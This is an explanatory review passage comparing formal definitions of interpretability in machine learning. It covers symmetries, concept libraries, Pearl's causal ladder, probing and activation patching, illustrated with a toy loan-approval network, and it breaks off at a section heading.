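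Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable τ and h. Taken alone, the formula allows even absurd translations. For example, if τ turns every input into "an applicant" and every output into "a decision", a user who infers "a decision" from "an applicant" is right about every lending model. They therefore require translations to be sound, which they define using concepts. A concept pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those for which all the sentences are true, and the sentences are exactly those true of all the objects. A sound translation changes the words but keeps the same objects. "Red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". "An applicant" is not a sound translation of A = 1 because it covers twice as many people.

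Checking every input can also take too long. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion images a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly state that the number of possible images exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. They propose finding a small set of concepts that carries everything in the input relevant to the output, and checking only the combinations of those concepts. In the loan network the only such concept is income, so two rows need checking instead of four. For images, someone still has to show that the model's "red" covers the same pictures as the user's "red", and in practice researchers settle for training the model to agree with labelled examples.

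### Four symmetries

In mathematics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves something unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of replacing z with −z, which doesn't alter the absolute value |z|. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, now hold that correct prediction is necessary for interpretability but not enough. They define an interpretable model as one that satisfies four symmetries, which they hypothesise are sufficient:

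1. Inference equivariance, as before, with h drawn from the kinds of model that the user can think with.
2. Information invariance. The input X can be compressed into a Z that carries much less information, H(Z) ≪ H(X), without losing anything that bears on the output Y. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X adds nothing about Y once Z is known.
3. Concept-closure invariance. The model's variables cover the same objects as the user's words for them.
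4. Structural invariance. The rule that leads from concepts to output has a form that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum.

Their example for the fourth symmetry is a model that tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds:

P(Y = 1) = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β),

where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A student can think only in weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To match the model when at most one condition holds, she needs b = β and w₁ = w₂ = α. When both hold, her sum is then 2α + β and the model's is β, so she fails unless α is zero. A researcher can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 only when both conditions hold. By giving it a weight of −2α she matches the model exactly. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

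The loan network doesn't qualify for the test because Barbiero and colleagues exclude as trivial any model whose output depends on a single input. They also disqualify several popular methods. Scoring each input's contribution fails information invariance because it uses the full input. Decision trees fail concept closure if their questions are about single pixels. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many, fail structural invariance.

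Barbiero and colleagues introduce causal intervention only after defining interpretability, as something people can do with an interpretable model, so a model can satisfy their definition without anyone having intervened on it. Intervening on a concept means replacing whatever normally determines it with a constant, which they treat as a special case of updating probabilities on evidence.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise two objections in *Position*. The first is that the definition doesn't explain how a broken symmetry makes an existing interpretability method go wrong. The example of the student partly answers this. Because of the broken symmetry, she can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly with a weighted sum and a cut-off. But that is an error by a user. An engineer who relies on a sparse autoencoder learns from the definition only that the autoencoder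 is disqualified, not which mistakes to expect.

The other objection is that researchers who look only for structure that fits human concepts may overlook structure that affects what the model does. Joshi and colleagues call this a streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. This seems the more serious problem for an auditor. If the bank's network relied on a combination of facts that has no name, the network would correctly count as uninterpretable under the definition, but the definition wouldn't help the auditor find the combination. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which quantity they want to know, which interventions are relevant to it, and which rival explanations they can't distinguish with the evidence (the problem of identifiability).

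### Interpretability in the form of a model

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write a model as f_θ(x), where x is the input, θ the parameters and f the form of the function. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate the model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They mean primarily the form f and how it depends on θ and x. For example, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1. They compare interpretability with description length, the size of the shortest exact description of something, but don't derive a measure from the comparison.

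Newton's law and shallow decision trees pass their test. They consider AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, extremely difficult to interpret. They treat explainability as a further step, in which scientists connect a model they have already interpreted to what they know about the world.

If the bank had instead used a weighted sum, approving applicants when w_A·A + w_B·B exceeded some threshold, the form would be equally simple whatever the weights. But whether postcode could ever affect a decision would depend on the weights, and if w_B were 0 it never would. Gambhir and colleagues allow for this when they say "primarily", because special values such as zero can make a model simpler. Still, a regulator who wants to know whether postcode matters is asking about θ, which a definition based on f does not address.

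### Predicted and observed effects

Unlike the definitions so far, the one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) requires experiments on the inside of a model. The paper's language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible output token y a score called a logit, ℓ_y. An attribution divides the credit for that logit among input tokens or concepts.

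The definition is relative to five choices: an attribution method, a family of interventions, a written description for each concept, a tolerance ξ, and a coverage threshold ζ. A model is inherently interpretable with respect to these if its training procedure produces models that meet all of the following conditions:

1. Nativeness. The variables that get credit are part of the computation that produces ℓ_y.
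2. Agreement. The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out, so that |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ. Here Δℓ_y is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ_y is the change calculated from the attribution alone.
3. Validity. The interventions are of a kind that training covered, so the model isn't reacting to something it has never met.
4. Interpretation. Each description accurately tells people what its variable encodes.
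5. Coverage. The credited variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the researchers report what is left over.

The first three conditions are about causes in the model, and the last two are about how people interpret those causes. A variable described as "sports" could meet the first three and fail the fourth if it also carried hidden information about gender.

In the loan network, h1 and h2 have nativeness and h3 doesn't, because the rule for y doesn't use h3. To illustrate agreement, take an approved applicant and an attribution that gives h1 and h2 0.5 each. The attribution predicts that setting both units to zero lowers y by 1, and it does. The attribution also predicts that setting only h1 to zero lowers y by 0.5, but y stays at 1 because h2 is still 1. The attribution therefore satisfies the condition with ξ = 0 if the family of interventions contains only the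 joint change, but only with ξ of at least 0.5 if the family also contains the single changes.

Madsen and colleagues build agreement into their main model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Just before its last layer they insert a module that divides the model's internal vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The second, û, does the same for a much larger number of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so with W_y for the weights that lead to token y,

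ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Subtracting one concept from k̂ lowers the logit by exactly that concept's share, which makes ξ = 0 a matter of algebra.

The guarantee of exact agreement holds only for edits that keep ε at its old value, and it covers only the last step of the computation. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to h when the model runs. If an experimenter changed the activation of a concept and let the rest of the program run normally, ε would change by the opposite amount and the logit would not change. To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's vector in earlier layers, and the algebra of the last layer can't be used to predict how the layers in between will process it.

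Replacing an input token with the marker for a hidden token meets the validity condition in Steerling-8B, because the model was trained to fill in hidden tokens and its training included many such inputs. Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token and learn no marker for missing text, so removing a token from their input can fail the condition.

Madsen and colleagues measured four things in models whose training compute varied by a factor of about a thousand:

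- how well the module detects named concepts in text;
- how independent the named and unnamed parts are of each other;
- what share of the logit comes from concepts rather than the remainder;
- how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its label, as rated by another language model.

All four measures improved with compute, both in next-token models and in models that fill in hidden tokens, although the fitted curves explained only 49% to 75% of the variation. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results are decent evidence that the design doesn't ruin a model's performance, but weaker evidence that the model meets the definition, because none of the four measures compares a predicted effect with an observed one. The third measure also includes the contribution of unnamed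 concepts. If named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder contributed 1, 8 and 1 to a logit, the measure would be 90%, even though named concepts supplied only 10%.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the concept library on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words characteristic of 100 concepts and tried to name each one, and 55% of their responses rated the list as a recognisable concept. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people 3.50, and two kinds of deliberately wrong label 2.72 and 2.08. The library's labels are therefore good names for lists of words, but the interpretation condition concerns what the trained model's variables encode, and Madsen and colleagues rely on a language model's ratings for that.

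### Mechanistic explanations

Steerling-8B can be inherently interpretable while most of its layers remain opaque, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they define mechanistic interpretability as the study of neural network explanations that have four properties.

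A model-level explanation covers only the network and leaves out the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities or the tools the network can call. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, whereas an epistemic one may use convenient fictions. The 90% postcode rule, for instance, may help a loan officer but describes nothing that the loan network does. A causal-mechanistic explanation describes the process from start to finish without gaps. A statistical association, such as the one between postcode and approval, is not enough, and neither is a statement of a purpose or a general law. An explanation is falsifiable if an experiment could show it to be wrong.

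Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition called explanatory faithfulness. An explanation E is faithful to a model M, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i match the model's activations xᵢ. This is nearly Pan and Zhang's second formula, with a written explanation in place of the person. The four equations from the first section are faithful to the loan network in this sense. The rule "approved if and only if income is steady" always gives the right output, but it isn't faithful because it has no middle step.

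However, an explanation can match every activation and still get the causes wrong. Suppose it keeps the equations for the hidden units but replaces the output equation with y := h1. It still gives the correct value of every unit for every applicant. But it predicts that do(h1 := 0) will change the decision for an approved applicant, and in the model the decision doesn't change. The formula allows this explanation, but elsewhere in their paper Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation's causal structure to be faithful at each stage, which would rule it out. Causal abstraction is a stricter relation that compares the explanation and the model under matching interventions.

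They give no threshold for "closely", and they think no single threshold would suit every purpose. Someone who has to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who only wants to nudge its behaviour, and how to measure precision also depends on the purpose. They also note that their definition may be of limited help when a network works with tools or other networks, because the behaviour of the whole system may not follow from an explanation of one part.

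### Causes, users and numbers

| Definition | Mentions causes | Mentions a user | Yields a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-interpretability | No | Yes, as system A | Yes, u for a chosen δ |
| Inference equivariance | No, but a full match covers every change of input | Yes, as h | Only if someone decides how to weight the inputs |
| Four symmetries | No, interventions are a later use | Yes, in three of the four | No, a model passes or fails |
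| Form of the model | Only as how outputs depend on inputs and parameters | Yes, but not in a formula | No |
| Inherent interpretability | Yes, through interventions | Yes, through the descriptions | Yes, an error to compare with ξ and a share to compare with ζ |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes | No, though the best explanation depends on who wants it | No |

In Gall's definition, "the extent to which" requires a number and "cause and effect" requires interventions. Inherent interpretability is the only definition in the table that includes both a number and interventions. It is also the only one with which a researcher who is badly wrong about a model could find out by changing something inside the model and measuring the error.

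The definitions that include the user in the formula require a description of that user that nobody has. Pan and Zhang acknowledge this, and Barbiero and colleagues take the set of models the user can think with as given. To estimate h for a real loan officer, a researcher would still have to give her a forward prediction test.

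## Three grades of causal evidence

An experimenter tests a causal claim about part of a network by changing that part and measuring the effect on the output. Many published claims about networks rest on weaker evidence, often only a correlation between an activation and a behaviour. Judea Pearl's ladder of causation sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. It gives "observing" a cause the precise meaning that Gall's definition lacks.

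### Pearl's ladder

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, associate the three levels with seeing, doing and imagining. In symbols, for a possible cause X and an outcome Y, they are:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely y is among the cases where X happens to be x. For example, what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely y is if somebody sets X to x. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
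- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): how likely it is that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but not the other way round. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels open. Even experiments aren't always enough. Suppose that in a medical trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it under the first explanation and stayed ill under the second.

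*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, an undated teaching note hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that experimenters can't go back and repeat the trial on the same patient without the drug.

### Why did the model refuse?

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to language models that refuse harmful requests. In their example, x is the prompt, h is the set of activations at some layer, and y records whether the model refuses. They write h̃ for activations that an experimenter substitutes for h.

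| Level | Formula | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | p(y \| do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y) | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = refusal, although the model complied with x₀ | On this prompt, this change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

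The association could arise even if h does not affect refusal. An earlier layer might detect something else about the prompt and affect both h and refusal. Setting h directly rules this out, because the earlier layers no longer determine h.

Joshi and colleagues use the word "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer a question. A study can measure one quantity very accurately and still say nothing about the one in its conclusion. The loan network has a good example. If the question is whether the network uses h3, the estimand is

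P(y = 1 | do(h3 := 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(h3 := 0)),

which is 0, because the rule for y ignores h3. But a researcher who only compares applicants with h3 = 1 and applicants with h3 = 0 is estimating

P(y = 1 | h3 = 1) − P(y = 1 | h3 = 0) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

More applicants would only give her a more precise 0.8.

### The loan network on each level

The bank approves half of all applicants. The table shows how this share changes when a researcher selects applicants by a unit's value and when she sets the value herself. The last column is about an approved applicant with A = 1 and B = 1.

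| Units | Approved when the value is 1 | Approved when the value is 0 | Approved after setting it to 1 | Approved after setting it to 0 | Would the bank have turned her down if the value had been 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | No |
| h1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | No |
| h1 and h2 together | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The results for h1 are harder to sum up than those for h3. Setting h1 to 1 gets every applicant approved, so h1 influences the output, and h1 = 1 is sufficient for approval. But it isn't necessary, because the approved applicant has h2 = 1 and would still have been approved with h1 set to 0.

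The philosopher David Lewis required both. In his account, as summarised in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. By this test, the approval depends on neither h1 nor h2 alone. Switching off the three units one at a time would not change the decision, even though the applicant's income determined it. Finding the cause requires switching off h1 and h2 together.

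Joshi and colleagues see the same problem in claims that a component is "the mechanism" for a behaviour. An experiment may show that changing a component changes the output on average, but this doesn't show whether the behaviour would have disappeared without the component, or whether another component could have done the same job.

### Reading a property from activations

Much of the evidence at the level of association comes from probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs a trained network on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and records the activations a at one layer. She leaves the network's own weights alone and fits only the probe, which is often just a weighted sum squeezed into the range between 0 and 1:

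ŷ = σ(w·a + b).

A researcher trains a probe to predict sentiment from a network's activations, then tests it on reviews she held back. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe on layer 12 is right 92% of the time. This shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, meaning that a weighted sum of the layer's activations is enough to recover it. It doesn't show that anything later in the network uses it.

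Probes can mislead in two ways, and the loan network has an example of each. Suppose a researcher trains probes to read an applicant's postcode group. The probe on h1 is right for 90% of applicants because postcode and income usually go together, even though h1 never receives the postcode. The probe on h3 is right for every applicant, even though the network never uses h3. A test with equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant would reveal the problem with h1, because that probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. The h3 probe would still be perfect on this test, so the researcher has to change h3 to learn that the network doesn't use it.

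*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore asks for more than decodability before calling a pattern of activations a representation. Its criteria, adapted from the philosopher Harding, are

- information: a probe can read the property from the activations;
- use: removing the information makes the model worse at its task;
- misrepresentation: copying the information in from another input can make the model mistake this input for one that has the property.

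h3 fails the use criterion as a representation of postcode. A probe can read income perfectly from h1, and copying h1 = 1 into the run of an applicant with no steady income gets her approved, so h1 meets the misrepresentation criterion as a representation of income. But h1 fails the use criterion, because setting it to 0 for everyone does not reduce the network's performance while h2 remains. Together, h1 and h2 meet all three criteria. The criteria are reasonable, but a researcher who applied them only to single units would conclude that nothing in this network represents income.

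### From control tasks to monitors

Probing became popular in the late 2010s, when large language models such as BERT and GPT-2 began to outperform older systems and researchers couldn't explain why. Mueller and colleagues argue that these probing studies had no consistent baselines and often didn't test their claims with interventions.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a baseline called a control task, in which a probe learns random labels with no linguistic content. As Joshi and colleagues recount, probes could still reach high accuracy, which suggested that they were memorising labels instead of finding something in the network. A probe's score on real labels therefore means little unless it is well above its score on random ones.

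A control task can't detect information that is present but unused, like the postcode in h3. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tried to detect it with amnesic probing. They removed the information that a probe relied on from the activations, let the network keep running, and measured how much worse it did. How easily a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the network depended on it. Amnesic probing shifted the question from association to intervention. Much of the field was already moving that way, partly because Vig and colleagues had published a method in 2020 that scores neurons and attention heads by their causal effects.

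Later work has found further gaps between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. Joshi and colleagues cite results from 2024 in which a probe was accurate, but pushing activations along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite work from 2025 suggesting that a concept can occupy several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different data may find different directions for it.

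Probes can still be useful as monitors. A monitor's signal need not cause the behaviour it detects. It only has to correlate with that behaviour and still work on inputs unlike those in the monitor's training data. Kramár and colleagues (2026) developed probes to monitor Google's Gemini models, and reported failures on such inputs as well as a successful deployment. Joshi and colleagues cite that paper as an example of claims that match their evidence.

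### Do papers claim more than they show?

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often authors use words that suggest stronger evidence than they have. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models, published between 2021 and 2026, and rated each claim twice. One rating was for the method: 1 for observational methods such as probing, 2 for interventions such as ablation, and 3 for methods that they counted as counterfactual, such as tests of necessity. The other was for the wording. "Correlates with" scored 1, "mediates" scored 2, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" scored 3. Then

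gap = max(0, wording − method).

A paper that trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" grammar has a gap of 2.

The annotators were language models. Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, read the papers, extracted the claims and rated them. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then each rated the same claims independently, using a fixed prompt. People defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers, oversaw the first round of ratings and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

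One claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method to rate. Of the other 185 claims, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two for 23. Papers that looked for circuits had gaps in 64% of their claims on average, compared with 35% for applied papers. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the strong wording.

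Joshi and colleagues summarise this as "roughly half", but the annotators disagreed too much for the figure to be very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a target of 0.6 in advance. All seven models gave the same rating to the wording of only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models. Even Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% using the fixed prompt.

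Joshi and colleagues consider 47% to 54% the robust range. They get the lower figure by disregarding the gap in 12 claims where it came only from conventional phrasing. This range accounts for one coding decision but not for disagreement between annotators, so "between a third and two thirds" would be a safer summary. The models may also share biases, since they were all trained on text that includes this literature. And the papers weren't a random sample.

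The bigger difficulty is the verb "encodes". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can find the information. Their codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual level, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Under the checklist, the paper about grammar has no gap. The codebook also treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study is therefore better evidence of loose vocabulary than of false findings, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it to show that the findings are untrustworthy.

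### Rerunning the same input

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have produced "Rome" if layer 5 had contained its activations for "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

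1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background factors behind this particular case.
2. Action: make the change, here by replacing the activations at layer 5.
3. Prediction: run the rest of the process with the background factors held fixed.

Activation patching carries out the replacement step by copying activations from one run into another. Joshi and colleagues say patching lacks the structural model needed for the other two steps.

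A strong objection to this is that the background factors for a single pass through a network are the input and the weights, and the researcher has both. Abduction is difficult with a patient because nobody can list everything about her that affected her recovery, or treat her again from the same starting point. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes networks as deterministic functions and experiments on them as "perfectly reproducible". Bareinboim and colleagues likewise note that anyone who has the mechanisms can answer any causal question by simulating them. The network's program is the structural model that Joshi and colleagues ask for, so the researcher can run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, replace only layer 5 and read the answer.

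The objection holds for counterfactuals about activations. The last column of the loan table came from this kind of rerun. Joshi and colleagues partly concede the point, since their codebook lists single-prompt patching as a counterfactual method. It also matters for their study of papers, where the typical one-level gap came from describing an intervention in counterfactual language. A rerun can support the claim that an output would have been different on this prompt, but it can't justify calling a set of components "the circuit", because another set might pass the same test.

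The software around a network often draws the next word at random, which complicates the rerun. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single draw decides whether a model refuses a request. The model refuses with probability 20%, and an intervention on its activations would raise this to 60%. The software draws a number r between 0 and 1 and refuses if r is below the probability of refusal. In the recorded run the model complied, so r must have been at least 0.2. With the same r, the intervention would have produced a refusal only if r was below 0.6, and the chance of that is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. In a fresh run under the intervention, the model would refuse with probability 60%. The interventional and counterfactual answers therefore differ, so the researcher needs the abduction step. If the software saved r, she can skip that step and get a definite yes or no.

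Her answer still applies to only one prompt and one replacement value, zero. A network may respond to zero differently than it would to the absence of the information, however that absence is defined.

### Counterfactuals about human concepts

People who ask why a model refused a request usually want to know what in the request caused the refusal. The cause could be the request's toxicity or something that often comes with toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Mueller and colleagues use this example to explain why causes inside a model matter, since a model that reacts to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well in new situations.

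The counterfactual would be "the model would have complied if the request had not been toxic". No variable in the program is called "toxicity", so a researcher has to decide what the same request would look like without it. She can rewrite an insulting sentence politely, but this may also change its length, its tone and who it mentions. She can change activations that seem to track toxicity, but they may track other things too. She can run each version exactly, but she can't tell from the results which version is the right one.

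This kind of mistake is possible even in the loan network. Suppose an analyst has seen only applicants with A = B. Every unit then matches both income and postcode, and she happens to label h1 and h2 "postcode". She reruns the network for an approved applicant with both units set to 0, and the decision changes. She concludes that the bank would have turned this applicant down if she had lived in the other group of postcodes. The rerun was exact and its result is correct for h1 and h2, but her conclusion is false because the bank approves applicants with A = 1 and B = 0.

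For this kind of counterfactual, Joshi and colleagues are right that nobody can test whether a model separates sentiment from topic without examples in which one changes and the other doesn't. They call for "controlled supervision", which here means examples chosen for this purpose. For the loan network, one example is enough, an applicant with a steady income who lives in the second group of postcodes, for whom h1 and h2 are 1 and h3 is 0. The bank already has records of such people, who are 5% of its applicants. For toxicity, somebody has to find or write the examples, and people may disagree about which requests are toxic.

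## How surveys classify methods and metrics

Researchers have published hundreds of methods for explaining models and close to a hundred metrics for judging the explanations. Surveys classify the methods mainly by when a researcher uses them and which part of the model they describe. These categories help readers find a method that suits their model, but they often don't show whether the method's results are associations or the effects of an intervention.

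### Four distinctions between methods

Four distinctions recur in the surveys:

- Built-in methods produce a model that people can read as it is, while post-hoc methods explain a model after training.
- A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the whole model.
- A model-agnostic method works on anything that takes inputs and returns outputs. A model-specific method needs something more, such as the weights or a particular architecture.
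- An input-level explanation is about the features that go into the model, and an internal one is about its components.

| | One decision (local) | The whole model (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Hierarchical attention network | Decision tree |
| Post-hoc, model-agnostic | LIME | TREPAN |
| Post-hoc, model-specific | Saliency map | Network dissection |

A hierarchical attention network classifies documents and gives each word and sentence a weight that readers can inspect. TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, grows a decision tree that imitates a neural network, adding questions where they most improve the tree's match to the network. A saliency map uses derivatives of a network's score for a label to highlight the pixels that most affect that score. Network dissection compares each neuron's activations with a large set of labelled images to find which concept the neuron responds to.

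A model-agnostic method has to work at the input level because it has no access to the model's components. A model-specific method can work at the input level, as saliency maps do when they score pixels, or at the component level, as network dissection does when it labels neurons.

Many methods also fit two cells. If the bank makes its decisions with a tree, the tree is a built-in explanation. If TREPAN grows the same tree to imitate the bank's network, it is post-hoc, and someone has to check how well it matches the network. Another awkward case is a large language model that explains its own answers. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, put self-explaining models in the built-in category and included explanations that users get by prompting, even though a user writes the prompt after training. (They considered it very unclear how accurately such explanations describe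 the model's decision-making.)

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, avoid some of this trouble by treating their categories as tags, so one method can have several. They also add a "semi-local" category between local and global, for explanations of what a model responds to across a class of images.

### Sorting methods by component

Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, focusing on methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks. They sorted the methods first by network component and then by timing, because they thought engineers usually care more about what a method does to a network than when someone uses it. The table gives one example from each of their main cells.

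| Component | Built-in | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning with specialised weights | Weight masking |
| Neurons | Continual learning with added neurons | Ablation |
| Subnetworks | Modular architecture | Circuit analysis |
| Representations (a layer's activations) | Disentanglement | Probing |

Continual learning trains a network on new tasks without letting it forget the old ones. Some versions make certain weights or neurons specialise in one task, so people can naturally describe them by that task. A modular architecture has separate parts for separate jobs, and disentanglement encourages each neuron to respond to a single concept. Weight masking finds the weights that a network needs for a task by switching off as many of the others as possible. The remaining weights also form a subnetwork, so weight masking belongs in two rows.

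The cell for post-hoc work on neurons includes both ablation and network dissection, although they provide evidence of different strength. In the loan network, dissection would label h3 as a postcode unit, and ablation would show that h3 doesn't affect the decision. Räuker and colleagues explain in their text that ablation can help establish a causal relationship and that methods based on derivatives can't do so directly, but their categories don't reflect this difference.

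They also warn about "frivolous" neurons, which a network can do without. h3 is frivolous, and so is h1 as long as h2 stays in place.

Mueller and colleagues sort research by the type of mediator, meaning a variable through which an input influences an output. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but each layer carries so much information that finding an effect there explains little. Neurons are easy to list but often respond to several unrelated things. Directions in activation space can match human concepts better, but there are infinitely many, and researchers generally must train another model to find useful ones. Attention heads are few enough to test one at a time, but most have several functions.

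Groups of neurons are a natural choice for the loan network, because h1 and h2 matter together. The network has only eight possible groups of hidden units, counting the empty one, so a researcher can try them all. A layer of 50 neurons has more than 10¹⁵ possible groups, which is too many to try.

Mueller and colleagues' second question is how researchers search for important mediators. Readers can learn more about the evidence from the search method than from the type of mediator.

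| Search | Example | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Change every component in turn | Activation patching | Effects of interventions |
| Estimate those effects from derivatives | Attribution patching | A fast approximation, sometimes inaccurate |
| Train on labelled examples | Probe | Association |
| Train to match a hypothesis under interventions | Distributed alignment search | Effects of interventions |
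| Train without labels | Sparse autoencoder | Association, until someone intervenes on the features |

Searches that start from a hypothesis can miss features that nobody thought to look for. In 2023, for example, one group studying a network trained on the board game Othello assumed that it represented pieces as black or white. Another group later found that it represented them as "mine" or "my opponent's", switching at every turn. Searches without labels can find such unexpected features, but they return many features, which researchers then have to test to see which ones affect the output.

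Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also distinguish between neurons, circuits and algorithms. In the loan network, a claim about a neuron might be that h1 copies income. A claim about the circuit might be that income reaches the decision through h1 and h2, and a claim about the algorithm might be that the network approves people with a steady income. A network without h2 could run the same algorithm, so evidence for an algorithm is not evidence for a particular circuit.

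### Sorting methods by causal question

*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* classifies methods mainly by whether they are causal. It puts LIME, saliency maps and decision trees under "traditional" interpretability, which it associates mainly with the lowest level of Pearl's ladder of causation. It argues that traditional methods consider only correlations and can't estimate how changing a feature would alter a prediction.

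This is too harsh on LIME, which by the survey's own description changes the input, runs the model on the changed versions and fits a simple model to the results. For an approved applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, it can set A, B or both to 0. The network then returns 0, 1 and 0, and a linear fit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. A researcher with only records of applicants with A = B could not have got this answer from them. Mueller and colleagues also call LIME correlational, which is fair if they mean that the fitted model only imitates the original, but the data behind the fit still come from interventions on the input.

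*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* divides causal work into four categories:

- methods that estimate how a component affects the output;
- methods that generate counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change to an application that would get it approved;
- work on fairness;
- work that uses interpretability to check causal relationships found in data, or that combines interpretable models with estimates of real-world effects.

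The first two categories usually concern causes in the model, while the other two often concern causes in the world. For example, one definition of fairness in the survey counts a decision as fair if the person would have received the same decision in a counterfactual world where she belonged to a different demographic group. If the groups are postcodes, the loan network passes when the counterfactual means editing B on the form. It may fail when the counterfactual means living in the other district, where a rejected applicant might have had a steady job. The heading "causal interpretability" therefore covers claims that need different kinds of evidence.

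Wan and colleagues use four dimensions, which are Pearl's ladder and the purpose, coverage and form of an explanation. They argue that choosing the last three largely determines the method. The loan network is a counterexample. A researcher might want a post-hoc explanation of the whole model, given as a single number for how much h3 matters. Both the association of 0.8 and the effect of 0 from the earlier comparison fit that description.

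A more promising approach is to sort the claims instead of the methods. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023), in *What's Your Use Case?*, split the general goal of a mechanistic interpretation into separate claims, each needing its own kind of evaluation. They did this partly because people may be unable or unwilling to write down a detailed mechanistic model, let alone evaluate one.

### Three levels of evaluation

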